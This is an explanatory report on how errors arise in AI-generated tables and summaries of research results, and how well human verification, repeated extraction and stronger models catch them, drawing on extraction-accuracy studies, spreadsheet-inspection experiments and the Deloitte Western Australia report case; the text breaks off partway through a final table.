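# Human verification and stronger models as safeguards for AI-generated tables and summaries of research results

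## What is being checked, and what counts as an error?

Researchers now use AI models for much of the work of collecting and reporting numbers. A model may fill a table with results from a set of papers, or run experiments itself and write up the results. Some of the numbers are wrong, and readers can't tell which ones by looking at the table. Research teams can catch these errors in several ways, which differ in the resources they need, how many errors they find and which errors they miss.

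In a case from October 2026, a Deloitte report contained both references to sources that do not exist and wrong sums. The government of Western Australia had paid the consultancy A$166,000 for the report, a cost-benefit analysis of merging three universities in Perth. Deloitte stated in the document that it had used generative AI to help gather research, summarise information and proofread, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Western Australia seeks refund from Deloitte over flawed AI-aided report*. Critics, starting with a post on Reddit, found the false references. Deloitte called these minor errors, and the government told it to fix and reissue the report. Guardian Australia then found the wrong sums in the appendix. Two costs of a merger between Curtin University and the University of Western Australia added up to A$659 million, but Deloitte had printed A$399 million. The government asked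 for a fast refund, although its spokesperson said it had been told that the errors changed neither the modelling nor the findings. A month later the state suspended Deloitte from government work, according to Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026).

The fake references cite sources that do not exist, which a reader can discover by looking for them. The A$399 million is an arithmetic error, which anyone can find by adding the two costs, without opening another document. It is unclear whether AI was involved, since calculation is not among the uses that Deloitte declared and the firm did not answer Guardian Australia's questions. Times Higher Education's *Merger cost-benefit analysis slated as ‘nonsense’* (2026) reported that critics also complained of "flawed" assumptions and "nice round numbers". This is a different kind of complaint, because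 a poor assumption can appear in the table exactly as its author intended, and comparing the table with its source will not expose it.

Outsiders caught the references after publication; Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) credits "internet sleuths". In a similar case a year earlier, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of the price of a federal report after Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, alerted the press. According to Fortune (2025), the report cited academic papers that do not exist and included a made-up quotation attributed to a court judgment.

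### Two kinds of table

The *source* is the paper, dataset or experiment log that a number should come from. A *cell* is one entry in a table, and people count accuracy and errors by cell. *Extraction* means taking a value from a source and entering it in a table. The *producing model* is the AI model that wrote the table or summary being checked.

In the more common of the two products, the sources are published papers. Systematic reviews gather all the studies on a question, and the people who write them need a table with one row per paper and one column for each thing they want to know. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* (Simmons, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement at the UK Health Security Agency. The software splits the text of each paper into chunks and, for each question, picks the chunks that seem most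 relevant. A language model then writes an answer from those chunks into a spreadsheet. If the software picks the wrong chunks, the model doesn't receive the number the reviewers want.

One of their questions asks for the participants and groups in a study. For a trial of COVID-19 testing in schools, a human reviewer's answer included 99 schools, 102,859 students and 11,798 staff in the control group, and 102 schools, 111,693 students and 12,229 staff in the intervention group. Each of these six numbers is correct only next to the right group and the right kind of count, so a table that swaps two of them is wrong even though all six appear in the paper.

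The other product is a results table or written summary that an agent makes from its own experiment files. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, running programs and reading their output. The files are logs and results that usually no human has read. They may hold several runs of what looks like the same experiment, such as a trial run, a run that crashed, and a rerun with one setting changed. An agent can easily take a real number from one run and report it as the result of another. But a program can read these files, so an agent can record which file and run it used for every cell. This record is the cell's *provenance*.

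### One table and its possible errors

In this invented example, an agent tests whether removing poor images from the training data improves a small image classifier. It tries two filters, A and B, and plans five repeats of every run. Its logs support the following table.

| Run | Test accuracy (%) | Change from baseline (points) | Training time (minutes) | Peak memory (GB) | Repeats completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
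| Baseline | 81.4 | – | 90 | 9.8 | 5 of 5 |
| Filter A | 83.9 | +2.5 | 126 | 9.9 | 5 of 5 |
| Filter B | 80.7 | −0.7 | 84 | no record | 2 of 5 |

The agent could get seven of these fifteen cells wrong in seven different ways.

| Error | Cell | Correct | Faulty | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit | Baseline, test accuracy | 81.4 | 84.1 | Two digits changed places |
| Misattributed number | Filter A, test accuracy | 83.9 | 86.2 | 86.2 is Filter A's accuracy on another set of images, the validation set |
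| Omission | Filter B, repeats | 2 of 5 | blank | The reader cannot tell that the average rests on two runs |
| Wrong unit | Filter A, training time | 126 | 2.1 | The agent entered hours under a heading of minutes |
| Wrong sign | Filter B, change | −0.7 | +0.7 | A loss became a gain |
| Wrong arithmetic | Filter A, change | +2.5 | +3.5 | 83.9 minus 81.4 is 2.5 |
| Invented value | Filter B, peak memory | no record | 9.7 | The log holds no such measurement |

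Some of these errors are much easier to see than others. The arithmetic error is visible from the table alone. The invented 9.7 looks plausible beside 9.8 and 9.9, so the checker has to search the log to discover that it isn't there. The misattributed 86.2 is even harder to catch, because someone who searches the log for "86.2" will find it and may mark the cell as correct. To catch this error, the checker has to read what the number in the log measures.

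An error in one cell can also cause errors in others. An agent that mistakes 86.2 for Filter A's test accuracy will then subtract 81.4 and report a gain of 4.8 points. The subtraction is correct, so the two wrong cells are consistent with each other.

The last type of error is a claim in the summary that goes beyond the results in a correct table. Suppose the agent writes "Filtering the training data improves accuracy" when one filter gained 2.5 points on one dataset and the other lost 0.7, on two repeats. A checker who only compares the table's cells with the logs will not catch this error.

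### How bad is an error?

A count of wrong cells gives a slip in the last decimal place the same weight as a reversed sign. Simmons and colleagues graded errors by severity instead. For 173 entries from 24 papers, two reviewers separately compared the model's answer with the one in a review the team had already published, then agreed on a grade. An error was major if it misrepresented the data badly enough to damage the review, and minor if it did not affect the review's results, as when the model placed a study in "a city in Scotland" and the paper named Glasgow. The team defined hallucination as data that appeared nowhere in the paper.

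The reviewers graded 72 entries as accurate, 48 as containing minor errors and 37 as containing major ones. In another 8 cases the model returned nothing, in 6 the paper did not state the information outright, and in only 2 the model invented something. The reviewers also judged that 118 entries would have been acceptable from a human colleague, so 68% of the output was acceptable although only 42% was accurate.

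The model in that study, LLaMa 3-70B, dates from 2024 and is weak by present standards, so neither percentage is a good guide to how a current model would perform. Of the 101 entries that were not accurate, 85 misstated something that was in the paper. Invention, the main public worry about AI errors, was the rarest category. Only 5 of the 21 entries on participants, which contain most of the numbers, were accurate, and 6 had major errors.

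### When the human reference is not the last word

Evaluators measure a model's accuracy against a *reference standard*, the set of values they treat as correct. These values usually come from people who did the same extraction by hand. Evaluators count every departure from them as the model's error, which can be badly misleading.

Long, Boscardin and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination vs interpretation*, used a published review of AI in medical education in which people had answered 17 questions about each of 187 publications. They put the same questions to language models and analysed in detail where GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, disagreed with the human answers, which it did for 769 of the 3,179 answers (24.2%). For each disagreement, another model checked the two answers separately against the text of the publication, and the researchers sorted the faults that turned up.

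In 330 of the 769 cases, both answers were complete and the publication supported both. In another 253, at least one answer lacked detail or fell into a category next to the best one, without being plainly wrong. The remaining 186 cases contained a real inaccuracy. Only the human answer was wrong in 138 of them, only the model's in 47, and both in one. An evaluator who scored the model against the human answers would have counted 769 model errors, sixteen times the 48 inaccuracies that Long and colleagues attribute to it. The inaccuracy rate was 4.37% for the human answers and 1.51% for the model's.

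The number of disagreements varied widely by question. Titles had 4. Summaries of a study's results had 83, but in 73 of those both summaries were defensible. The question with the most disagreements, 97, asked for a rating on a four-step scale of how far a study's use of AI had changed a teaching task, and the answers often differed by one step. Long and colleagues also had people answer five of the questions again from scratch for 30 of the publications. The two sets of human answers agreed with each other no better than the model's answers agreed with the human ones, so it is hard to attribute the disagreements to the model.

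The 1.51% figure has several limitations. The researchers examined only disagreements, so any mistake that the model and the human both made among the other 2,410 answers went undetected. A language model compared the answers with the publications, and it may also have missed mistakes. The team had reworded its questions until agreement with the human answers stopped improving, and it has applied for a patent on the method. The most important limitation for tables of results is that the questions called for text or categories and rarely for a number.

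Numbers leave less room for interpretation, but they can still be ambiguous. "Number of participants" may mean those who entered a trial or those whose data the researchers analysed. In the example above, one person might read 126 minutes of training time from the log and another 118, because the second left out the time spent loading images. Both read the log correctly, but the column heading was too vague. Long and colleagues suggest an easy way to find such columns in advance: have a model answer the same question several times. If the answers vary, the researcher tightens the definition and tries again. If they still vary, the question probably has more than one good answer. Consistent answers are less informative, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

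A workable rule is that a cell is wrong when the source does not support it under the column's definition. Disagreement with a human reference is a reason to recheck the source.

### Ways of catching errors

There are two basic ways to check a value against its source. In *verification*, the checker sees the entered value and compares it with the source. In *re-extraction*, a second person or model takes the value from the source without seeing the first result, and someone then compares the two. If they differ, someone checks the source again to decide which is right. This step is called *adjudication*.

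A check's *recall* is the share of the real errors that it finds, and its *precision* is the share of its findings that are real errors. If a checker marks five cells as wrong in the table with all seven faulty cells, and is right about four of them, recall is 4/7 (57%) and precision is 4/5 (80%). Low recall leaves errors in the table, while low precision wastes the time of whoever follows up the findings and may lead them to "correct" a cell that was right.

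One safeguard is to produce the table with a stronger model, meaning a more capable one, so that there are fewer errors to find. A person can also verify the finished table, with or without a checklist, either in full or only in the cells that matter most, but may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A second person or model can re-extract the values blind. A second model, perhaps a stronger one, can review the first model's output, although the two may share weaknesses and so make the same errors more often than they would by chance. Finally, code can redo the arithmetic and compare cells with log files. A few lines of code would have caught Deloitte's A$399 million figure.

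## Does a stronger producing model make checking unnecessary?

Using a stronger producing model takes less effort than any other safeguard, since nobody has to open the sources again. It also reduces errors, though it doesn't eliminate them. *Toward Autonomous Extraction and Building of Machine-Readable Molecular Models from Publications* compares five models that collected the parameters of molecular models from 21 papers. Each model had 8,166 values to find over repeated runs. GPT-4o, from 2024, got 69% of them right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, got 96%.

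Most of that gain came from fewer omissions, which fell from 2,151 with GPT-4o to 76 with the stronger model. Wrong values fell only from 401 to 231. GPT-4o gave fewer values in total, so these counts slightly understate the improvement in accuracy. Among the values each model gave, the share that were wrong fell from 6.7% to 2.9%. Even so, the stronger model mainly removed blanks, which are easier to notice than wrong values.

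### Why published accuracy figures differ so much

*Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, by Kasireddy, Chow and colleagues, reports some of the best results. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, to extract 117,889 data points from 20 articles on cancer treatments, and compared these with human extractions. Of the values the model extracted, 98.2% were right (precision), and it found 96.6% of the required values (recall).

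The model took 4.5 minutes per article, or 64.5 minutes with a person verifying its output. Extraction entirely by hand took about 240 minutes. Skipping verification would therefore save an hour per article, but 1.8% of the 117,889 values were wrong, which is about 2,100 errors, or roughly 100 per article.

Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, got a much lower figure in health economics. They repeated a human review of what pancreatic cancer costs health systems, using the AI features of a commercial review platform. The software extracted an average of 72.93% of the items in a study correctly. It made errors in every study but did not invent any data. Costs had the highest share of wrong values (25.37%), while basic study characteristics had the lowest accuracy (62.75%).

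The choice of model explains only part of this gap, because the same model can score high in one study and low in another. Three studies tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. *End-to-End Reliability of Automated Systems for Diagnostic Evidence Extraction* (Kravchuk, Rodas Garzaro and colleagues) had it extract the results of two tests for bladder cancer. *Automating data extraction in meta-research* (Simsa, Buts and colleagues, 2026) asked it 18 questions about each of 43 psychology papers. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026) asked it for 22 facts about each of 91 papers on AI and brain scans.

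| Study | Accuracy of GPT-5.2 | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kravchuk and colleagues | 94.8% | The same whole number as the reference |
| Simsa and colleagues | 88.7% | The same meaning as the reference, as judged by a person |
| Sulaimanov and colleagues | 46.5% | An exact match with the reference, after some standardising of formats |

The scoring method explains much of why the lowest figure is so low. All four models that Sulaimanov and colleagues tested scored 0% on the column for a paper's main performance result, because they wrote the result differently from the reference, for example as a decimal instead of a percentage. When the team counted answers with the same meaning, the models had found the result in 89.0% to 97.8% of the papers. The journal's name matched in only about a third of cases, although the models very likely could find it.

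The studies also used different source papers and gave them to the models in different forms. In the psychology papers, the five models that Simsa and colleagues tested got the sample size right 98.1% of the time. In the brain-scan papers, GPT-5.2 got it right 4.4% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 57.1%. Sulaimanov and colleagues attribute the errors to the difficulty of distinguishing the size of the main patient group from other numbers in a paper. Another possible cause is that they gave the models only the plain text of each paper, while Simsa and colleagues submitted the original PDFs. Plain text can separate a number in a table from the row and column headings needed to interpret it.

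Accuracy also depends on the kind of value being extracted. Models do best where a paper states the answer explicitly in one place. Simsa and colleagues found 97.2% accuracy for the number of measurements per day, but 72.6% for the software packages used in an analysis. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues suggest that cost data were extracted poorly because papers report costs inconsistently, which makes interpretation necessary. Older models were particularly weak on clinical results. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on sepsis trials. The models handled 82% to 92% of the background items without error but only 28% to 81% of the outcomes, mostly because they left values out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not show this weakness in the cancer articles, where its precision on outcomes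 was 98.7%.

In the psychology papers, the choice of column mattered more than the choice of model:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Asked for a human check | Cost for 43 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 7.3% | 1.4% | $10.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.6% | 8.7% | 0.6% | $2.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9% | 10.1% | 1.0% | $6.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.7% | 8.8% | 2.5% | $2.41 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.6% | 9.3% | 11.0% | $0.71 |

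GPT-5 mini looks much worse than the others mostly because it flagged cells for a person to check, following the prompt's instruction to do so when unsure. Its share of wrong answers was two percentage points higher than that of Opus, which cost fifteen times as much. Each model read each paper only once, so the small differences in this table may be due to chance.

Using a more elaborate procedure with the same model is not a dependable substitute for using a stronger model. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) compares three extraction methods with six models on 90 papers about growing crops together. Simply asking the model for the table gave the best score with all six. This was partly because the other methods sometimes failed to return a table, but among papers where every method returned something, the simple request still scored best with four models.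 Better instructions can help, though. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, found that prompts written for a particular medical field raised recall by up to 15%. Kasireddy and colleagues had also refined their system on seven articles from the same reviews as the test articles, which probably contributed to its high score.

Copying a plainly printed number from a table is now the easy part. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), from November, reports that all the models tested could copy numbers from a table and generally agreed on the values, but disagreed about which rows to include. In one paper, several models skipped variants of a method that they apparently took for side experiments. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes a similar pattern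 for seven leading models on 18 papers about how strongly calcium binds to proteins. The models had more trouble with the context of a measurement, such as the form of the protein involved, than with the measured number, and such errors produce misattributed numbers.

### Errors in the reference standard

Some of the errors that these studies attribute to models are errors in the human reference. Simsa and colleagues went back to the papers for 65 cells in which most of their models disagreed with the reference, and changed the reference in 20 of them (30.8%). This made the scores fairer but perhaps slightly too high, because the team did not recheck cells where most models agreed with the reference.

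*Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) compared two models' answers with a human review of 536 simulations of COVID-19. GPT-4.1 scored 77.95% and the newer GPT-5.0 scored 81.67%. On whether a simulation built on an existing one, the two models agreed with each other in 87.1% of cases, but with the human answers in only 77.6% and 80.0%. The paper takes this as a sign that the human answers may be inconsistent. That is plausible, but both models come from OpenAI and may misread the same passages in the same way.

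Li and colleagues avoided part of the problem by building their own reference from the text of 58 trials instead of copying the values from published meta-analyses. This keeps out other people's copying errors but requires a second full extraction.

A correct reference is also not always the only right answer. In *Can large language models accurately compute descriptive statistics from structured datasets?*, ChatGPT and Claude matched the output of Stata, a statistics program, in 92.3% of 624 comparisons. All the mismatches concerned quartiles, which divide a dataset into four equal parts. Statisticians calculate quartiles in more than one valid way, and the models used a different one from Stata.

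### How models misread tables

Even with a perfect reference and a clear question, a model can take the wrong value from a table whose structure it has parsed correctly. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a data referencing error and divides it into incorrect citations and omitted information. In an incorrect citation, the model gives a value that doesn't match the table, often because it has mixed up two columns. Asked for an actress's next award after 2008, one model gave the name in the "Organization" column instead of the one in the adjacent "Award" column. In omitted information, the model leaves out information needed for the answer. One model counted October festivals row by row but missed the one on 23 October.

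Yang and colleagues had models answer questions about tables, then gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the correct answers and used it to look for data referencing errors. People who inspected its judgements found 92.67% of them correct. On a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made at least one such error in 14.04% of its responses. Explicitly instructing it not to miscite or omit anything reduced this only to 12.50%. The format of the table also made little difference.

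The errors occur partly because the rows and columns of a table look so much alike. The team also suspects that the model gives the table too little attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input. In preliminary experiments, making the model attend more to the table just before it cited a value reduced later errors. A model often repeats its mistakes because it relies more on what it has already written than on the table.

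Larger models make fewer data referencing errors, at least within one family. Among the Qwen3 models, the rate fell from 35.52% at 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size) to 16.18% at 4 billion and 14.04% at 8 billion. The pattern does not hold across families. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had the lowest rate, 5.71%, and Meta's Llama4-Scout had the highest, 46.48%, though both were among the larger models in the study. Extra training on table tasks raised another model's share of correct answers from 43% to 76%, but its error rate also rose slightly, from 17.56% to 19.29%.

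In the range that Yang and colleagues studied, which they describe as 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, larger models therefore misread tables less often but still do so. The leading commercial models fall outside that range. They probably make fewer of these errors, but these figures don't show how many fewer. The rates also count whole responses, so the share of wrong cells would be lower.

Ordinary accuracy scores can hide this problem. Of the Qwen3-8B responses that contained a data referencing error, 46.89% still reached the right final answer. The equivalent in a research summary would be a correct conclusion accompanied by a wrong number.

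### From cell accuracy to table accuracy

An accuracy of 98% sounds high, but a table has many cells. If a model gets each cell right with probability *p*, a table of *n* cells contains *n*(1 − *p*) errors on average. If the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one cell makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that the whole table is correct is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. For a table of 200 cells:

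| Accuracy per cell | Expected errors | Chance of a table with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | less than 0.01% |
| 98% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

At 98% accuracy, the table will almost certainly contain an error. At 99.9%, it is probably correct, though roughly one table in five or six will still contain a mistake. A team that wants a 95% chance of an error-free table needs about 99.97% accuracy, or one wrong cell in 3,900. The overall accuracy figures above are all well below that.

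In practice errors are not independent, as the bladder cancer results show. Each table has four cells, which count the patients a test correctly identified as ill, correctly identified as healthy, wrongly identified as ill, and wrongly identified as healthy. Kravchuk and colleagues ran every system 20 times on 11 such tables. Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate, got 21 of 880 cells wrong, or 2.4%. If those errors had been independent, about 20 of its 220 tables would have contained at least one. Only 6 did, because a model that takes its figures from the wrong place tends to get several cells wrong at once.

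When errors cluster, their average number stays the same, but more tables are error-free than the formula predicts, and the faulty ones contain more errors. All six faulty tables came from two papers, each of which Claude read correctly in 17 of 20 runs. One error shifted the test's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, by 10.6 percentage points. A researcher who ran the extraction only once would not know whether that run was faulty.

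### Comparing models with people

The best argument for relying on a strong model is that people also make mistakes, and often more of them. Kravchuk and colleagues had four clinicians each do the same extraction work as the AI systems once, including five cases where the right answer was that the paper did not give the numbers. The clinicians were right in 40 of 64 extractions. On two of the tables, none of the four matched the reference, while the AI systems matched it in 159 of 160 attempts. Simsa and colleagues cite earlier research that found extraction errors in about two thirds of published meta-analyses, although these errors changed the statistical significance of a pooled result in only 7% of cases. Long and colleagues also found more inaccuracies in the human answers than in GPT-4o's.

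So a person working alone is a poor standard for judging models, and a strong model may well be the better choice for a first extraction. But nobody had checked each clinician's figures, and careful reviews don't normally rely on unchecked figures. The reference used to find the clinicians' errors was also human work, but it had been adjudicated. These results support replacing a person with a model more than dropping the check.

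A stronger model also can't recover a number that the paper doesn't contain. Under a strict prompt, the four AI systems correctly declined to fill in the five unanswerable tables in 399 of 400 attempts. Kravchuk and colleagues then tried a looser prompt that let three general-purpose models reconstruct missing counts from percentages. Every extraction was now correct on the tables with clear answers, but on the four ambiguous ones the models produced numbers in 22 of 36 attempts and declined in the rest. Nobody can score those numbers because there is no agreed right answer. The researcher has to decide whether a reconstructed count belongs in the table, and needs to know which cells contain one.

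### Knowing which cells are wrong

Four errors in 200 cells would matter little if the model marked them. Simsa and colleagues asked their models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average rating of 0.921 and a success rate of 0.926, so its ratings were about right overall, but they were less useful for picking out individual errors. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, Opus rated the right one higher about 77% of the time and GPT-5 mini did so 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Simsa and colleagues suggest using low ratings to decide what a person should look at first, but not treating the ratings as the only measure of trust.

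Blank cells are not much help in finding errors either. In the brain-scan papers, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote "not reported" for only 26 values that the reference contained, compared with 101 for GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate overall, but 97.3% of its errors were wrong values in filled cells.

*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* classes an error as systematic when a model misses the same value in all five runs. Repeated runs don't expose these errors. A different model may catch them, but when *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* ran GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in parallel on orthopaedic studies, both were wrong in 3.9% of the fields.

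## How many errors does a person find when checking a finished table?

On average, people find somewhat more than half of the errors in a table of numbers, but the share depends heavily on the kind of error. In one experiment, people caught 82% of wrong digits, while in another, fewer than one in ten people noticed certain faulty formulas.

### Checking a single cell

To verify a cell, a person has to find the right place in the source, work out which quantity belongs in the cell, compare it with the entered value, and decide whether any difference is an error. Any of these steps can fail. A checker can miss the misattributed 86.2 in the earlier example at the second step, because the number is in the log. Searching for "Filter A, test set" instead of the number avoids this mistake but takes longer. The last step can fail because a vague column heading may leave it unclear whether a difference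 is an error.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people check values against a table in *Bias in the Loop*. They recruited 2,784 US residents through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with one value "according to the AI", such as the company's indirect emissions in 2020, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves, modelling the wrong ones on errors that language models had made in earlier work. Seven of the ten tables counted towards the score, and four of those seven values were wrong.

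| Planted error | Share caught | Step at which a checker would fail |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong digit | 82% | Comparing |
| A real number from the wrong year or type of emissions | about 77% | Identifying the quantity |
| A number that broke the rules of the task | 31% | Deciding |

The rules required, for example, that a value cover the whole company and be in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Every screen showed the rules at the bottom, but participants still missed more than two thirds of the errors that depended on them. Participants also rejected correct values. Only 21% accepted the correct value for BlackBerry, which required knowing that companies can calculate the emissions from their electricity in two ways.

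Misattributed numbers were only slightly harder to catch than wrong digits, but the participants had a single small table, so they had nothing to search for. The gap would probably be wider in a long paper with separate tables for each group and follow-up date. The participants were members of the public, though, and a specialist would presumably do better on the rules.

### Evidence from spreadsheets

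*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that people checking spreadsheets found an average of 60% of the errors across nine experiments with over 1,000 participants. Many spreadsheet errors are in formulas, so the task differs somewhat from checking copied numbers, but in both cases the inspector works through a table cell by cell.

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Panko had sixty students look for eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three, and took steps to keep them from rushing. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) reports that individuals caught 63% of the errors and groups caught 83%. Discussion seems to have contributed little, because *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) pooled the results of students who had worked alone,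 in every possible combination of three, and arrived at 81%.

If three people each found 63% of the errors and their misses were independent, they would together find 95%. The groups fell well short of that because some errors are hard for everyone to find, so adding checkers helps less than it would if misses were independent.

Planted errors might be harder or easier to find than real ones. Aurigemma and Panko (2010) tested this in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, using 44 spreadsheets in which students had made 97 real errors. Other students, who didn't know whether their spreadsheet contained any errors, found 56% of the 97, which is close to the results with planted errors. They found 69% of the slips made while entering something in a cell, but only 48% of the errors that came from planning the wrong calculation. There was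 a similar difference with the emissions tables.

Experience helps less than one would expect. In a 2004 thesis described by Aurigemma and Panko, Warren Anderson gave a spreadsheet with 15 planted errors to 65 people with an average of almost seven years' experience. They found 37% of the errors, and only 32% of the participants noticed a typing error in the data. In an earlier experiment by Dennis Galletta and colleagues, experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than inexperienced ones but found no more errors.

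*Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) notes that people in Panko's 1999 experiment detected omissions much less often than other errors. A blank cell under a column heading is easy to see, but a checker who goes through the table cell by cell never reaches a missing row. To find it, she would have to start from the source and check whether everything there has a place in the table.

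These rates give a rough estimate of how much checking can help with the earlier example, a 200-cell table at 98% accuracy, which has four errors on average. The figures below again assume that errors are independent, and also that the checker never makes a correct cell wrong.

| Check | Errors left | Chance of a table with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1.8% |
| One person who finds 60% | 1.6 | 20% |
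| Three people who together find 83% | 0.7 | 51% |

The second assumption is generous. If the checker wrongly changes 1% of the 196 correct cells, she adds about two errors, and the table ends up with 3.6 errors instead of 1.6, which removes most of the benefit of checking. When errors are rare, a team should therefore recheck every proposed correction before accepting it.

Reading through a table to see whether the numbers look reasonable is not a substitute for checking it in detail. Panko found no evidence that doing this with spreadsheets substantially reduces errors or catches the most serious ones.

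### Why people miss errors

One reason is automation bias. A week before the emissions task, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with favourable attitudes accepted more wrong values. The sceptics rejected more correct values, but they caught enough more errors to be more accurate overall. This held after Beck and colleagues accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task, but it is still only a correlation. Every participant saw the words "according to the AI", and no group saw the same values attributed to a person, so the experiment can't show how many errors people missed because they trusted a machine.

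Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected one, and this extra effort led them to reject fewer values than the other participants did. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was about the same or slightly higher (68% against 66%). Someone checking a real table nearly always has to make the same effort, because a wrong cell needs a replacement.

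A related problem is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), researchers told participants that an AI model was 85% accurate, although it was right in only 66.5% of test cases. They included cases where the AI was wrong and participants knew enough to notice the error, and they varied the time available for each decision. Beck and colleagues cite the study as evidence that anchoring grows stronger when time is short. A hurried checker is therefore more likely to accept the number already in the cell.

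Fatigue limits how much one person can check properly. Aurigemma and Panko report that the standard method for inspecting software code line by line restricts a session to about 100 statements and two hours, because longer inspections find a smaller share of the errors. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) adds that inspectors also find a smaller share when they work faster. In the emissions experiment, people spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. At 48 seconds per cell, a table of 200 cells would take 2 hours and 40 minutes, which exceeds the two-hour limit even without the time needed to find the right page.

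People also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists know this effect best from visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. After a long run of correct cells, a checker expects the next one to be correct too and looks less closely. Using a stronger model to produce a table with fewer errors is therefore likely to make the checker less alert.

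It is still unclear how strong the effect is for tables of results. In the emissions experiment more than half of the scored values were wrong, whereas a good model might get one cell in fifty wrong. Beck and colleagues made the first three values all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, and this had no noticeable influence on how they judged the next seven. But three correct values are too few to make anyone careless. Panko cites an engineering handbook that doubles the expected rate of human error when a task involves very little stress, which fits the idea that monotony makes people careless. Detection rates from experiments with many errors are therefore probably higher than people would achieve on a nearly perfect table.

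Checkers are also poor judges of their own thoroughness. Panko points out that people are aware of the errors they fix but don't know how many remain. Someone who has corrected six cells may feel that the check succeeded, whether the table contained six errors or twelve.

### Human checks of AI output in practice

The best evidence from working reviews comes from Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025). *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* compared two procedures side by side on 63 studies in six ongoing systematic reviews, which yielded 9,341 data elements. In one procedure, Anthropic's Claude extracted the data and a person verified them, while in the other, people did all the work. The adjudicators did not know which procedure had produced the results.

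| | Claude with human verification | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect data elements | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of the available data correctly extracted | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of the extracted values that were right | 99.2% | 98.9% |

Verifying Claude's output also took a median of 41 minutes less per study than extracting the data by hand, although the researchers struggled to track time consistently.

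The difference in major errors is too small to mean much, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap (2.2% to 2.8% and 2.4% to 3.1%). The intervals for all errors don't overlap, but they are only as wide as they would be if the 9,341 elements were independent. Errors tend to cluster within a paper, so the real uncertainty is greater. It is safer to conclude that the AI-assisted procedure was about as accurate as the human one and faster.

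Almost every value the AI-assisted procedure produced was correct, so most of its remaining errors were omissions. This fits the spreadsheet experiments, in which verifiers were much better at checking existing entries than at noticing missing ones.

The comparison can't show what the human check added, because it had no third group in which Claude's output went unchecked. The 9.0% might be what was left after the verifiers had removed most of Claude's errors or hardly any. The models (Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released between late 2023 and mid-2024) were also old by present standards.

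A smaller experiment allows a rough guess at the missing figure. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) worked with 13 clinical research coordinators, the people who organise trials at a hospital or clinic. Each coordinator extracted information from two trial protocols, the documents that set out how a trial will run. For one protocol, they corrected a spreadsheet where necessary after an AI system had filled it in, and for the other they started from an empty sheet. The system used two OpenAI models from 2024, mainly GPT-4o mini.

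The median time was 90 minutes with the pre-filled sheet and 150 minutes with the empty one, and quality was also higher with the pre-filled sheet. Babaeipour and colleagues separately scored the same system's unchecked output on all 23 protocols in their collection, so the three results can be set side by side. Scores are out of 100.

| Category | AI system, unchecked | Pre-filled sheet, corrected by a coordinator | Empty sheet |
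|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events | 78.0 | 76.3 | 45.5 |
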